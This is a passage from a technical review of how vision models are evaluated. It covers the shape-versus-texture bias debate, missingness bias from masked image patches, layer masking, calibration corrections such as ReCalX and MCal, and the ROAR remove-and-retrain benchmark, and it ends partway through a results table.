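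Another objection is that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives a network more evidence of texture than of shape. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, had already tested this by fading the background of the same images to white. They showed each network a reference image, one with the same shape and one with the same texture, and checked which of the other two produced internal features closer to those of the reference. ResNet-50 matched by shape only 2% of the time with the original backgrounds and slightly more than half the time with white ones. Every other model's score also rose with white backgrounds.

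The background matters, but the new scores are hard to interpret. A ResNet-50 with random weights also matched mostly by shape, possibly because the outlines in the two images overlapped exactly. When Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions, all the models still matched by shape more often than chance. Geirhos and colleagues had also found a weaker texture bias when they cropped textures to the outline of an object on a white background.

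The last objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape. Geirhos and colleagues had asked another ten people to ignore shape and report texture, and these people still often chose the shape, but they used the same icons. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name both cues in cue-conflict images. On average, these people got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. Some of the original participants may therefore also have chosen shape because they could not tell what the texture was.

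Networks also had trouble with the images. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from their full set of labels, the top label matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, on average. About three quarters matched neither, and the shape-bias formula leaves those answers out. These figures suggest that the images are still very unfamiliar to a network, even though Geirhos and colleagues chose style transfer to keep them close to natural images.

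### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues also raised a more basic objection: a cue-conflict test shows which cue has more influence on a network's output when two cues disagree, but in ordinary photographs the cues agree. They therefore altered one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, a design they call suppression.

They took 50 ImageNet photographs in each of the same 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

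- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour and so smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

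Twenty people each saw one version of every picture for a fifth of a second, then chose a category from an alphabetical list or pressed a "not clear" button. A network was counted as correct only if it gave the right category more than 50% confidence. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| Model or people | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
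| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. They argue that the reliance on local shape isn't built into the architecture, because a modern training recipe raised ResNet-50's score from 28% to 62%.

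### Seams, unequal doses and selected photographs

Shuffling the pieces of a photograph also creates straight seams across it, which no ordinary photograph has. The 28% could therefore reflect the seams as well as the loss of local shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a control. They copied the two-pixel-wide strips along the seams of a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled original, which adds a visible grid but leaves everything else in place. Accuracy, again as a share of accuracy on the originals, was as follows:

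| Network | 4-by-4, seams only | 4-by-4, shuffled | 8-by-8, seams only | 8-by-8, shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 81% | 55% | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 84% | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 96% | 86% | 91% | 35% |

Shuffling always did more harm than the seams alone, so Burgert and colleagues are right that seams cannot explain the whole effect. But in the table, the standard ResNet-50 lost 46 points to seams alone on the 8-by-8 grid, about half of the 93 points it lost to shuffling. Burgert and colleagues do not draw this inference, but seams may also account for a large part of the loss in the main test. However, the control did not include the 6-by-6 grid used in that test, and it slightly overstates the effect of the seams because the strips interrupt real contours.

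The two cues were also not suppressed equally. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue survived, on a scale where 1 means no loss. The bilateral filter left texture at 0.52, while shuffling on the 6-by-6 grid left shape at 0.18. The main comparison therefore removed about half the texture but about four fifths of the shape, and a stronger filter might have reduced ResNet-50's performance more. On other image collections, the researchers also tried a Gaussian blur, which leaves texture at only 0.35, and found broadly the same pattern as with the bilateral filter. The texture score is capped at 1, so we can't tell from the shuffled images' perfect score whether the seams added fine detail.

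The choice of photographs may also have affected the results. For most categories, Burgert and colleagues used the pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Confidence on such a picture can fall a long way before it drops below 50%, so ResNet-50 may look more robust here than it would on typical photographs. Burgert and colleagues do not make this point, but their check across all 1,000 ImageNet classes is consistent with it. In that check, accuracy after the texture filter averaged 62% of its unfiltered level, compared with 80% in the main test, although choosing among 1,000 classes is also harder. Disrupting local shape still did more harm than reducing texture in 88% of the classes.

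The scoring rule made less difference. When the researchers accepted the top-ranked category even with less than 50% confidence, the standard ResNet-50's score for disrupted local shape rose from 28% to 36%.

The improvement from modern training has more than one possible explanation. The recipe includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another, and random erasing, which overwrites a rectangle. Burgert and colleagues warn that such training may resemble the suppression test. CutMix may have taught the network to recognise objects from isolated pieces, though no experiment in the paper separates its effect from that of the rest of the recipe. Greater tolerance of seams does not seem to explain the improvement, because on the 8-by-8 grid the seams alone reduced the performance of the two versions of ResNet-50 about equally.

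The suppression test can detect reliance on texture. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on five datasets of aerial and satellite pictures, whose classes include textured areas such as fields and housing. The same filter substantially reduced accuracy on all five. Its mild effect on ordinary photographs is therefore unlikely to be due to the filter being too weak.

### Attempts to settle the dispute

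Kim and colleagues proposed a replacement for both tests, called REFINED-BIAS, which never combines two cues in one picture. It has 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories, such as clocks and hourglasses, have distinctive shapes, and their images show white contours on black. The other ten, such as strawberries and brain coral, have distinctive surfaces, and their images consist of rearranged patches from inside the object. The score for each image is 1 divided by the rank of the correct label among all the network's labels, so a correct label in second place earns ½. ResNet-50's average scores were nearly equal, at 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture.

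This method avoids a weakness of the shape-bias formula, which gives the same result for a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as for one that recognises 80% and 20%. In adversarial training, a network learns from images altered slightly to mislead it. The strongest form of this training raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 74%. But the network's shape score on REFINED-BIAS fell to 0.429, so its higher shape bias did not mean that it had become better at recognising shapes.

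The even balance for ResNet-50 partly depends on the categories used, because the shape and texture scores come from different objects. Harder shapes or easier textures would change it. White contours on black are also close to the line drawings that Geirhos and colleagues thought too unfamiliar to be a fair test. Kim and colleagues reply that convolutional networks gave the correct top label for 46% of their shape images and 63% of their texture images, far more than for cue-conflict images. The networks can therefore use these images, but unfamiliarity could still cause many of the remaining errors.

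Kim and colleagues criticise the suppression test because it did not show the expected increase in shape preference after training designed to encourage shape recognition. This assumes that the training works as intended. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, give a reason to doubt that assumption. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different object, such as an elephant, in another. A network passes only if it recognises both objects, and it has to use the arrangement to do so because the patches are identical. With nine categories, guessing succeeds about once in 81 attempts.

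Training on repainted photographs greatly raised the shape bias of networks but hardly changed their scores on this test. The best transformers came close to human performance. ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to performance on the test, where two transformers with about 75% accuracy on ImageNet scored 24% and 78%. Doshi and colleagues also checked whether a network could find the answer from the joins between patches. A network that can see only small neighbourhoods, including the joins, scored near chance.

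In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) defends a modified version of the texture-bias result. Kayyam accepts that textured backgrounds distort the original experiment, but objects that the suppression test does not fully remove either cue. To avoid both problems, Kayyam trained small networks on 28-by-28-pixel images in which squares always had stripes and circles always had dots, so either cue was enough to tell them apart. When Kayyam swapped the textures in the test images, the networks classified by texture. They also did better on images with only texture than on images with only shape, so the conflict and suppression tests agreed.

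Kayyam concludes that the texture bias comes from the architecture of convolutional networks, whose small filters and pooling favour local patterns over long-range structure. The experiment gives limited support for this, because texture also beat shape in the transformer and the fully connected network that Kayyam tested, neither of which is convolutional. The toy images also can't show what a network learns from photographs, where neither cue is perfectly reliable. Kayyam treats whether networks have an inherent bias as a separate question from which cue is more informative in natural images.

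### Preference under conflict and reliance on ordinary photographs

Both main results can be true of the same model. Suppose a network has 16 categories and adds 3 to the logit of "cat" for a cat's shape and 4 for a cat's fur, and that it treats every other animal the same way. An ordinary photograph of a cat gives "cat" a logit of 7 and every other category 0. Removing the fur lowers the "cat" logit to 3 and confidence in "cat" to 57%, while removing the shape instead lowers them to 4 and 78%. The network passes the suppression test in both cases. On a cat with elephant skin, however, "elephant" has a logit of 4 and "cat" has 3, so the network chooses the texture category and its shape bias is zero.

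Texture or shape alone may be enough for a network to classify an image when the other is missing. A preference for texture when the two conflict therefore doesn't show that the network needs texture to classify ordinary photographs, and good performance without texture doesn't show that the network doesn't use it.

The disagreement is also partly about what "texture" and "shape" mean. A fragment of a bottle's outline can belong to a texture in the cue-conflict experiment, but Burgert and colleagues count it as local shape. Kayyam argues in the abstract of *Position* that most evidence for shape bias reflects such fragments and not an understanding of the whole object. The suppression results are compatible with this, because the standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the researchers cut photographs into nine pieces and shuffled them.

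That 83% accuracy, and the 80% that remained after the texture filter, are firmer evidence than the 28% for disrupted local shape. Unfamiliar images can easily cause a network to make mistakes, but unfamiliarity is unlikely to make it choose the right one of 16 categories four times out of five, so the altered photographs must still have contained enough evidence for those answers. The drop to 28% reflects both the loss of local shape and the effect of the seams, and the published controls do not show how much each contributed.

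## Blacked-out patches and missingness bias

Removal tests often cover parts of a photograph with black squares. Like the seams in a shuffled photograph, these squares add structure that ordinary photographs don't have. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that ResNet-50 tends to label photographs with scattered black squares as mazes, crossword puzzles or cartons. They used the term missingness bias for a systematic skew in predictions caused by the fill itself rather than by the loss of what it covers.

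### A flatworm becomes a crossword puzzle

Jain and colleagues divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 square patches, 16 pixels on a side. They removed more and more patches and recorded how the predictions of two networks changed. They painted the removed patches black for ResNet-50 and left them out of the input for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They call the second method dropping tokens, where a token is the list of numbers that represents one patch inside a transformer.

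They removed patches in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. They ranked the patches using a saliency map from a standard ResNet-50 as a rough guide to relevance, and used the same order for both networks.

One of the photographs showed a flatworm. ResNet-50 labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. ViT-S labelled it a flatworm twice and a sea slug once.

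The other photographs followed the same pattern. ResNet-50's predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes when the photographs were intact, but concentrated on a few unrelated classes when half of each photograph was blacked out, regardless of the order in which patches were removed. ResNet-50 also changed its label quickly when the least salient patches were removed first. To check whether the new labels still made sense, Jain and colleagues measured their distance from the original labels in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Once a quarter of the patches were black, ResNet-50's new labels were largely unrelated to the image. ViT-S mostly kept its original label, and when it changed, the new label was usually a related one.

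Jain and colleagues argue that removing the least relevant patches should remove little evidence, so the black squares probably caused most of those changes. This argument depends on the saliency map, which may have ranked some useful patches too low. The predicted labels are better evidence, because missing content could make a network unsure or wrong but would not explain why it labelled photographs of many different things as mazes and crosswords.

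The result also held for several other convolutional networks, including VGG-16, Inception and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour per pixel made little difference. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise objects in fully blurred photographs, so blur removes less evidence than the other fills. The bias was also weaker for very large patches.

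Jain and colleagues also trained both kinds of network to list the objects in a scene, then blacked out the people in 21,634 photographs. The rest of the list changed more for ResNet-50 than for ViT-S. An engineer who tested only ResNet-50 might conclude that it relies on people to recognise other objects, even though the black areas themselves cause some of the change.

### Why a convolution cannot leave a hole

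A convolutional filter needs a number at every position in its window, and there is no number that marks a position as missing. If a researcher sets a region to black, the filter responds as it would to a black object.

The hole also shrinks from layer to layer, a problem that *Designing BERT for Convolutional Networks* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes in training networks to reconstruct masked images. The windows of a convolution overlap, so a window centred just inside the hole also covers some visible pixels and usually gives a non-zero response, which the next layer treats like any other. With 3-by-3 filters, a hole 16 cells wide shrinks to 14 cells after one layer and 12 after two, and disappears after eight. ResNet-50 also shrinks its feature maps, until each cell of the last one corresponds to a 32-by-32 block of the photograph, four times the area of a black patch. The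 features in its final layers therefore mix real content with the artificial border, and none represents the hole alone.

A vision transformer's patches don't overlap, and each token includes its patch's position. The attention layers update each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, with weights that add up to 1. This works for any number of tokens. If attention gives three patches weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a researcher drops the first, the same calculation gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to the other two, and the average includes no substitute value for the dropped patch.

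Dropping tokens has limits, one of which is that a transformer can only omit whole patches. When a region did not line up with the grid, Jain and colleagues had to remove slightly more than they wanted. The remaining tokens also keep their positions, so the network could in principle still infer the shape of the removed region. Finally, a network trained on 196 tokens rarely or never sees an input of only 98. To check whether this matters, Jain and colleagues trained another ViT-S with half of its patches missing. It behaved much like the original, so the shorter input does not seem to disturb the network much.

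Dropping tokens also explains only part of the difference between the two networks. When Jain and colleagues blacked out the patches for ViT-S too, it still showed far less bias than ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) overstates the benefit of token dropping by describing it as free of missingness bias, because a similar method left most of the bias in place on medical scans.

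### Measuring the skew

Jain and colleagues measured the skew by the entropy of the predicted classes, which is highest when a network uses all its labels equally often and zero when it gives every image the same label. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, instead compare the labels before and after masking. Let *p*(*c*) be the share of intact images that the model assigns to class *c*, and *q*(*c*) the share of masked images. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, summed over all classes:

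Missingness bias = Σ *q*(*c*) × ln(*q*(*c*) / *p*(*c*))

Suppose a model labels half of a set of intact brain scans "tumour" and half "healthy". After masking, it labels 20% "tumour" and 80% "healthy". The bias is

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) = −0.18 + 0.38 ≈ 0.19

The result would be 0 if the masked scans had kept the 50–50 split, and 0.37 if the split had moved to 10–90.

The measure uses only the totals for each class. A model that labelled every tumour scan healthy and every healthy scan a tumour would score a perfect 0 on this set, as would one that labelled the masked scans by tossing a coin. A high score shows that masking has shifted the predictions, but they can be wrong even when the score is low.

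### Explanations that change with the fill colour

LIME builds its explanations from the classifier's responses to partly hidden images, so any bias in those responses ends up in the explanation. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared LIME's highest-ranked patches.

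They measured agreement by Jaccard similarity, the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. Two random sets of 20 patches out of 196 share about 2 patches, which gives a similarity of about 0.05. For ResNet-50, agreement between colours was only slightly better than chance. A user who picked a different colour would therefore get a largely different explanation of the same prediction.

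The eight colours are extreme ones, such as pure red and pure white, and the explanations might agree more with milder colours. For ViT-S with dropped tokens, the explanations had to match perfectly because the fill colour never enters the calculation, so their agreement is not evidence that they were right.

Jain and colleagues therefore also ran a removal test. They removed the top-ranked patches, again painting them black for ResNet-50 and dropping the tokens for ViT-S, and counted how many predictions survived. They used four rankings for each network:

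- LIME's explanation of that network
- LIME's explanation of a network with the same design but a different random seed
- LIME's explanation of the other type of network
- a random ranking

All four rankings changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate. ViT-S's predictions changed fastest with its own explanation, followed by the explanation from the ViT-S trained with the other seed. The ResNet-50 explanation and the random ranking had little effect on ViT-S.

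The ResNet-50 result has two possible causes. LIME may have produced poor explanations because it used black patches, or the test may have failed to tell good explanations from bad ones because it used black patches too. The test did distinguish the rankings on a ResNet-50 trained on partly blacked-out images, and that model's own explanation did best, but the training affected both the explanations and the test. Work on a different masking method helps to separate the two causes.

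### Layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for a way to give an already trained convolutional network something like the transformer's ability to ignore a patch. Their method, layer masking, keeps a second map beside the image that marks each position as visible or hidden. It works as follows:

1. Before each convolution, set the hidden positions to zero.
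2. Fill the hidden positions next to the visible area with the average of their visible neighbours, and repeat, moving inwards, until the border is as wide as the filter.
3. Apply the convolution with its original weights.
4. Update the map of visible positions. An output counts as visible if its window covered at least one visible input.
5. Where the network adds the outputs of two branches, keep only the positions that are visible in both.
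6. At the end, where the network averages each feature over the whole image, average over the visible positions only.

Step 2 removes the false edge. Suppose a row has two visible pixels with value 8 followed by two hidden pixels, and a filter subtracts each value from the one to its right. If the hidden pixels are filled with black, the row becomes 8, 8, 0, 0, and the filter gives −8 at the boundary. If they are filled with the neighbours' average, the row becomes 8, 8, 8, 8, and the filter gives 0.

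Step 6 keeps features at their normal strength. If a feature has values 6 and 4 at two visible positions and zeros at two hidden ones, an ordinary average over all four gives 2.5. Layer masking averages over only the two visible positions, which gives 5.

Earlier methods had parts of this design. *Sparsity Invariant CNNs* (2017) introduced a convolution that uses only the observed pixels, adjusts the result for how many there are, and passes on a map of visible positions. Tian and colleagues used a sparse convolution that computes an output only where the centre of the filter is visible, which stops the hole from shrinking. But in both cases the researchers trained networks with the new operation, and a removal test has to work on a network that is already trained. Balasubramanian and Feizi tried a related method, partial convolution, on such a network, and it did hardly better than black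 patches. Partial convolution scales up the responses at the edge of the hole to make up for missing inputs, which strengthens the false edges.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested layer masking on ResNet-50 with the same 16-by-16 patches. The figures are areas under the curve of accuracy against the fraction removed, so each is roughly the average accuracy over all levels of masking:

| Handling of hidden patches | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
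| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

In each column, the network's weights and the hidden patches are the same, and layer masking uses no information from the hidden pixels. When patches are hidden in random order, average accuracy is about 40 points higher with layer masking than with black patches. At least that much of the accuracy lost to black patches must therefore come from the fill and not from the missing evidence. The true figure could be higher, because layer masking may also reduce accuracy.

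The fill can also reverse the result of a removal test, as the rows for black and grey show. Black patches in random order lower accuracy faster than black patches over the most salient regions, so a random ranking would beat the saliency map. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered squares look like a maze or crossword, while the most salient patches tend to lie together. With layer masking, covering the salient regions does more damage than covering random ones, as it should. When they divided the images into irregular segments that follow the contours of the picture, hiding the most salient segments did far more damage than hiding random ones, even with black fill.

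Layer masking also helps to explain why Jain and colleagues' four rankings looked alike. Balasubramanian and Feizi made LIME explanations of ResNet-50 with each kind of masking, then tested them all by greying out the top 20 patches. Accuracy fell to 0.701 for explanations made with black patches, 0.609 for grey patches and 0.334 for layer masking. These results differed even though the test used a plain grey fill, so the poor quality of explanations made with black patches was probably part of the reason Jain and colleagues' rankings looked alike. Balasubramanian and Feizi also measured how well each explanation matched the outline of the object, on a scale where random scores average 0. Black patches scored 0.020 and layer masking 0.250. A match with the object makes an explanation plausible but does not show that it is faithful.

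The shape of a mask can also reveal what it covers. Masking a pair of sunglasses exactly, for example, leaves a black area shaped like sunglasses. To test for this, Balasubramanian and Feizi masked objects along their outlines, then cut each mask into four pieces and moved the pieces to the opposite corners of the image. Of the three methods, layer masking gave the lowest accuracy when the mask covered the object and the highest when the pieces were moved. They conclude that layer masking reveals the least about the object's shape. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape, because moving the pieces uncovers part of the object, and layer masking helps the network use whatever is visible. The effect of colour was easier to see. With black fill, the network often labelled a prairie grouse, which is brown, as a black grouse.

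Whether layer masking is the best way to mask an image depends on how the convolutional network was trained. Some training recipes include images with grey areas, and networks trained this way work well with grey fill. For a ResNet-50 trained this way, grey patches in random order gave an average accuracy of 0.723, compared with 0.605 for layer masking. EfficientNet and MobileNet, which were also trained with grey areas, did better with grey patches than with layer masking too.

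### Unreliable confidence on masked images

Deletion curves and most explanation methods use a network's confidence as well as its labels, and the confidence can become unreliable even when the label stays correct. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) measured the calibration of several networks on masked ImageNet photographs. They scored the error with the same KL divergence, here between how often each class is correct and the confidence the network gives it. In a two-class problem, a network that is 95% confident but right only 70% of the time has an error of 0.32.

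One standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a number called the temperature. With logits of 5 and 2, a classifier is 95% confident in the first class. At a temperature of 3, the gap between the logits shrinks from 3 to 1, and confidence drops to 73%. Engineers normally choose a single temperature using intact images. Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, chooses a separate temperature for each of several levels of masking, using masked images with known labels. The table gives the worst calibration error at any level, with hidden pixels set to zero:

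| Network | No correction | Single temperature | ReCalX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT (transformer) | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP (trained on images and captions) | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Using a single temperature increased the transformer's worst error, so calibrating a model on intact images does not guarantee that it will be calibrated on masked ones. The transformer's error of 0.262 also shows that its confidence is unreliable when researchers overwrite pixels. Blurring the hidden regions lowered that error to 0.037, but ResNet-50's error stayed at 0.416.

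To show why calibration matters for explanations, Decker and colleagues consider how much a group of features *S* improves a model's predictions compared with hiding everything. When cross-entropy, the usual training loss, measures the improvement, it splits into three parts:

Improvement from *S* = baseline error + information in the output − calibration error

The baseline error depends only on the model's output when everything is hidden, so it is the same for every group of features. The information term measures how much information the model's output contains about the true class when only *S* is visible. If two groups provide equal information but their calibration errors are 0.05 and 0.40, the second will look 0.35 less useful.

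This result concerns averages over a whole dataset. For explanations of single predictions, Decker and colleagues prove only a very loose upper limit on the distortion. At 95% certainty, the limit on the mean squared difference between the actual and ideal explanation is at least 4.9, even though that difference cannot exceed 4 for Shapley values of a probability, which lie between −1 and 1.

ReCalX made explanations of image classifiers more stable under tiny changes to the input. For LIME on ResNet-50, the average change in the explanation fell from 1.349 to 1.190. Stable explanations can still be wrong, but the researchers tested accuracy more directly on tables of numerical data by removing features and retraining the model. On an electricity dataset, removing the three features that ReCalX's explanations ranked highest raised the model's loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the uncorrected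 explanations.

ReCalX cannot undo the skew that Jain and colleagues found, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes their order. If the network labels a flatworm a crossword puzzle, it keeps that label after ReCalX, but with more realistic confidence.

### MCal and the claim that the bias is superficial

Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, can change the label as well as the confidence. It leaves the network as it is and adds a linear correction to its outputs. If *z* is the list of logits, the corrected logits are

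*R*(*z*) = *Wz* + *b*

where *W* is a table of weights and *b* a list of constants. Sridhar and colleagues fit both on pairs of images, one intact and one masked. The target for the masked image is the label that the original network gave the intact one. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each level of masking. The fitting problem is convex, which means that it has no false optima for the calculation to get stuck in, and their runs took seconds.

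They tested the method on medical images with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, painting the hidden patches black. They also tested it on medical text and numerical records. The table gives the missingness bias for the three image datasets, as the KL divergence defined above:

| Dataset | No correction | Average-colour fill | Single temperature | Retraining | MCal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
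| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.165 | 0.0267 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.186 | 0.0219 | 0.0043 |

MCal reduced the bias by a factor of at least 15 on each image dataset. It also beat retraining the network on masked inputs on seven of the eight datasets, all except the brain scans. The comparison favours MCal, because MCal used a separate correction for each masking level while one retrained network had to handle all of them. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single MCal correction for all levels usually does worse than retraining.

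Scaling by a single temperature made almost no difference on images, as expected, because it can't change the top label. But on one text dataset, the table shows a rise from 0.189 to 0.781 after temperature scaling. A positive temperature can't have this effect, so the figure probably reflects an error or another difference between the runs.

From these results, Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial artefact of a model's outputs rather than a deep flaw in how it represents images. This would clearly be right if, for example, masking added 3 to the "healthy" logit of every scan and changed nothing else. Subtracting 3 would then restore every label, which would mean the network had kept the relevant information. Sridhar and colleagues also found that predictions drifted towards "healthy" even when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours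 are most likely, so hidden tumours probably don't explain all of the drift.

But MCal is trained to output the original label even when the evidence for it is hidden. Sridhar and colleagues masked up to 15/16 of an image, which will often hide a tumour completely. "Healthy" is then a reasonable answer, but MCal's training still penalises it.

Suppose that the mask hides the tumour in every tumour scan. The network gives these scans logits of 3 for "healthy" and 1 for "tumour", and it gives healthy scans 3 and 0.5, so it labels them all healthy. The difference between 1 and 0.5 might come from swelling near the tumour, or from the scanner used for sicker patients. A correction that adds 2.25 to the "tumour" logit produces 3.25 against 3 for the tumour scans and 2.75 against 3 for the healthy ones. This restores every original label, and the bias measure drops to 0. Someone running a removal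 test on the corrected model would find that hiding the tumour doesn't change the label, and might conclude that the tumour did not matter.

This can only happen if the logits retain some trace of the original class. If they retain none, the correction can at best learn how common each class is. The bias measure cannot distinguish these cases because it compares only class totals. Accuracy on masked images is a better guide, but the paper is inconsistent about how the correction affects it. The text reports an improvement at every level of masking, while a caption describes accuracy as comparable with and without the correction. Higher accuracy would not settle the matter either, because the correction in the example also raises accuracy.

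Sridhar and colleagues also report that MCal improves explanations of the brain-scan model. With the correction, the patches that LIME and SHAP ranked highest came closer to preserving the original confidence on their own, which means better sufficiency. But MCal trains the model to keep its original answer on masked images, so sufficiency could improve for any ranking. The comparison does not include a random ranking, which would have tested this. Sridhar and colleagues also count the smaller effect of hiding the top-ranked patches as an improvement, but DeYoung and colleagues call this effect comprehensiveness, and a larger effect is better.

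Sridhar and colleagues also did not test convolutional networks, in which Jain and colleagues found the strongest bias, and they acknowledge that the bias may be harder to correct in some types of model. The brain scans have four classes, so *W* and *b* contain only 20 numbers. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes they would contain just over a million, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that a correction with so many numbers can overfit. Results from layer masking suggest that ResNet-50 may need more than a correction at the output. Averaged over all the ways of dividing and ordering the image, accuracy was 0.440 with grey fill, 0.510 with layer masking in only the early part of the network, and 0.560 with layer masking throughout. The hole's effect on the later layers therefore also lowered accuracy, although a linear correction might recover some of that loss too.

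## Removing pixels and retraining the network

Layer masking and MCal keep the network's trained weights and change how it handles a masked image. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) instead trained a new network on images masked in the same way, so that masked test images were no longer out of distribution. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), became widely used for evaluating attribution maps, but later researchers found that a retrained network can learn to use the masked regions themselves.

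### The ROAR procedure

ROAR works as follows:

1. Train a network on intact images, and compute an attribution map for every training image and every test image.
2. Choose a share of pixels to remove, from 10% to 90%.
3. In every image, replace that share of the pixels, highest-ranked first, with the average colour.
4. Train a new network of the same design, from random starting weights, on the altered training images. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
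5. Repeat step 4 until there are five trained networks, and average their accuracies.
6. Do the same with a random ranking and compare the results.

Removing the pixels that a good attribution map ranks highest should lower accuracy more than removing pixels by the random ranking. Hooker and colleagues added a second control, the Sobel filter, which ranks pixels by how sharply the brightness changes around them, without using the network. They tested 18 attribution methods with ResNet-50 on ImageNet and two other collections, Birdsnap (birds) and Food 101 (dishes). The tests required 540 altered datasets.

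An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%.

The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore contained enough information to classify most of the photographs, but the original network could not use it. Someone running an ordinary deletion test would attribute the whole 76-point drop to lost evidence, but retraining recovers all but 13 points. These figures don't show how the original network classifies intact photographs, because the new networks may have learned to use scattered pixels in quite different ways.

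### A toy problem with 16 features

Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data for which they knew the right ranking. Each example is a list of 16 numbers, given by

**x** = **a***z*/10 + **d***η* + **ε**/10

and its label is positive if *z* is above zero. Here *z* and *η* are random numbers drawn once per example, and **ε** is a list of 16 separate random numbers. The lists **a** and **d** stay fixed, and only the first four entries of **a** differ from zero. Four features therefore contain a weak trace of *z*, while the much stronger disturbance *η* affects all 16.

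In one experiment, a linear model was fitted and features were removed in the correct order of importance, in random order and in reverse order. The reverse order is the worst possible ranking because it removes the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly under this ranking, so a deletion test would have rated it as fairly good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

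The formula suggests why the model without retraining failed so early. The uninformative features tell the model about *η*, which it can then subtract from the others. A smaller version with three features makes this easier to see:

- *x*₁ = 0.1*z* + *η*
- *x*₂ = 0.3*z* + *η*
- *x*₃ = *η*

Each feature also has a little noise of its own, as in the full problem. The best linear model computes approximately −*x*₁ + 5*x*₂ − 4*x*₃. The *η* terms cancel, and the model is right about 86% of the time. Replacing *x*₃ with its average, 0, changes the output to 1.4*z* + 4*η*, which is mostly disturbance, and accuracy drops to about 61%. A retrained model would use *x*₂ − *x*₁ instead, which cancels *η* again and restores accuracy to about 80%. The loss of *x*₃ therefore accounts for only 6 of the 25 points lost, and the other 19 come from applying a formula that relied on *x*₃.

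### Most explanations did no better than chance

Hooker and colleagues started with three basic methods: gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, a variant of gradients that discards negative signals on their way back through the network. They then combined each method with SmoothGrad, which averages the scores from 15 noisy copies of each image, and with two variants. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each score before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores. If a pixel scores 3, −3, 3 and −3 in four copies, its final score is 0 with SmoothGrad and 9 with either variant.

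They also tried the reverse of ROAR, called keep-and-retrain, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest, so high accuracy is a good sign. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for both tests when a tenth of the pixels remained visible. The last two methods listed are based on plain gradients.

| Ranking | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Top 10% kept (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
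| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
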